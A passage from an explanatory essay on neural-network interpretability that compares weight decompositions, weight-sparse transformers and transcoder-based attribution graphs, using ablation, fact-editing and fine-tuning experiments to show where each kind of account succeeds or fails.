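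Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the model closes an angle bracket in a short mathematical expression. The full model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547, which fell to 0.015 when they removed the pieces that write the output of layer 1's attention. They then removed the same pieces from a circuit they had extracted. The probability stayed at about 1 when everything outside the circuit was switched off, so these pieces seemed irrelevant. It fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result, when the outside pieces were set to the most damaging values. Running a circuit on its own can therefore hide which parts the full model depends on.

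The pieces add up to the real weights, but they are not a complete explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues note that their graphs show how strongly one piece influences another, but not the function that connects them. They have only begun to study how pieces combine inside MLP neurons. They also lack a general measure of simplicity, and a different measure might select different pieces.

### Training a model whose weights people can read

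Researchers can also train a more readable network from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. Each component has few connections, which a researcher can follow directly. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

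*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

Making models sparse reduces their capability. The 2026 paper says only that such models retain "some" language ability. The comparison of circuit sizes uses models with similar loss, so it does not show how much larger a sparse model has to be, or how much longer it has to train, to reach that loss.

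A sparse model needs no stand-in, so an account of its weights describes the network that produces the answers, though most people use a different network. The 2025 paper also describes sparse models trained together with linear "bridges" that translate between their activations and those of an existing ordinary model. This could help explain the ordinary model, but the sparse model then becomes a stand-in and needs the same tests as a transcoder.

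### Predicting unusual inputs, edits and fine-tuning

An explanation of a network's weights applies to fewer networks than an explanation of its behaviour, so it should predict more about what that network will do on unusual inputs, after an edit, and after further training.

Explaining the weights has an advantage on unusual inputs. If all the parts add up to the original weights, running them together gives the original output on every input, including ones like (1, 1, 0), where the stand-in failed. However, a useful explanation names only the few parts that matter on a given input. In VPD, a neural network trained on ordinary text predicts which parts matter, and its predictions could be wrong on unfamiliar text. Bushnaq and colleagues' main tests vary which parts are switched on but don't vary how unusual the text is.

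Edits provide more direct evidence. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) changed single facts in the language model Gemma-2-2B, for example moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They made attribution graphs for the edited model using a transcoder trained on the original model. The replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on prompts about related facts. Training the transcoder further on the edited model's activations for general text did not restore the score.

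This is expected, because the transcoder was trained to imitate the old weights and does not change when they do. The error terms contain whatever the edit added. The graph remains reliable for facts that the edit did not affect, but it is least reliable about the edit's effects, which a developer who has just edited the model would want to check.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the opposite direction, from an explanation to an edit. They found a piece in layer 2 that is active on the first character of emoticons, and edited its output to promote the letter "o". The model then completed emoticons as surprised faces. This is a successful prediction about the weights, because the researchers chose the edit by reading the piece rather than by training on examples.

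Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to the weights. A LoRA trained on 10 examples caused fewer unwanted changes than the edit in nearby text but more in text generally. One trained on 947 examples did better than the edit on both. They also say that they picked an unusually easy case, in which a few pieces dealt only with emoticons. The experiment shows that a piece's description can be accurate enough to act on, but not that editing pieces is the best way to edit a model.

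Fine-tuning is where a purely behavioural account most clearly falls short. Suppose we take two equivalent versions of network A, written in terms of the input sum s, and fine-tune each to return 1 on (1, 1), with one gradient step of size 0.1 on the second neuron's readout alone:

| Version | Neuron's activation | Readout before and after | Output on (1, 1) after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) | 1 | −2 to −1.9 | 0.1 |
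| ReLU(s) − ReLU(2s − 2) | 2 | −1 to −0.8 | 0.4 |

The same step changes the second version four times as much. Even a complete account of the networks' behaviour could not predict this difference, because they behave identically. A parameter symmetry that has no effect when a model is used can still affect how further training changes it. The emoticon edit provides only limited evidence on whether a decomposition can predict the results of fine-tuning a real language model.

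### When a behavioural account is enough

On the pragmatic view of explanation, a substitute model's mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions. For example, one program may multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in schools. Someone who only wants to predict their outputs can use either program as a model of the other, even on unfamiliar numbers. An account of their behaviour is also more general, because it applies to every program that multiplies correctly, whereas an account of one program's code has to be redone for the next.

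Replacement models also have practical advantages. Lindsey and colleagues applied them to a commercial assistant, while Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition has been applied only to models of up to 67 million parameters. Several groups have since re-implemented attribution graphs for open models, according to Neuronpedia. Even an imperfect replacement model can help researchers choose which experiments to run on the original. Friedman and Song used their damaged transcoder to choose latents connected with an edited fact, then patched those latents in the unedited model. Patching the top 5% raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of latents chosen by their influence in the graph. The two sets suppressed the old answer about equally well.

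Someone who wants to know why a model completed one sentence with "Austin" can test the proposed steps in the original model without accounting for all its weights. A behavioural account is less useful to a developer who plans to change the model, or to someone worried about untested inputs. In the three-input example, the stand-in matched the original perfectly until it received (1, 1, 0).

Each kind of account can also be used to check the other. If an attribution graph contains a step from Texas to Austin, a decomposition of the same model should contain weights that carry out that step, and removing them should break it. If no such weights exist, the step is an artifact of the transcoder.
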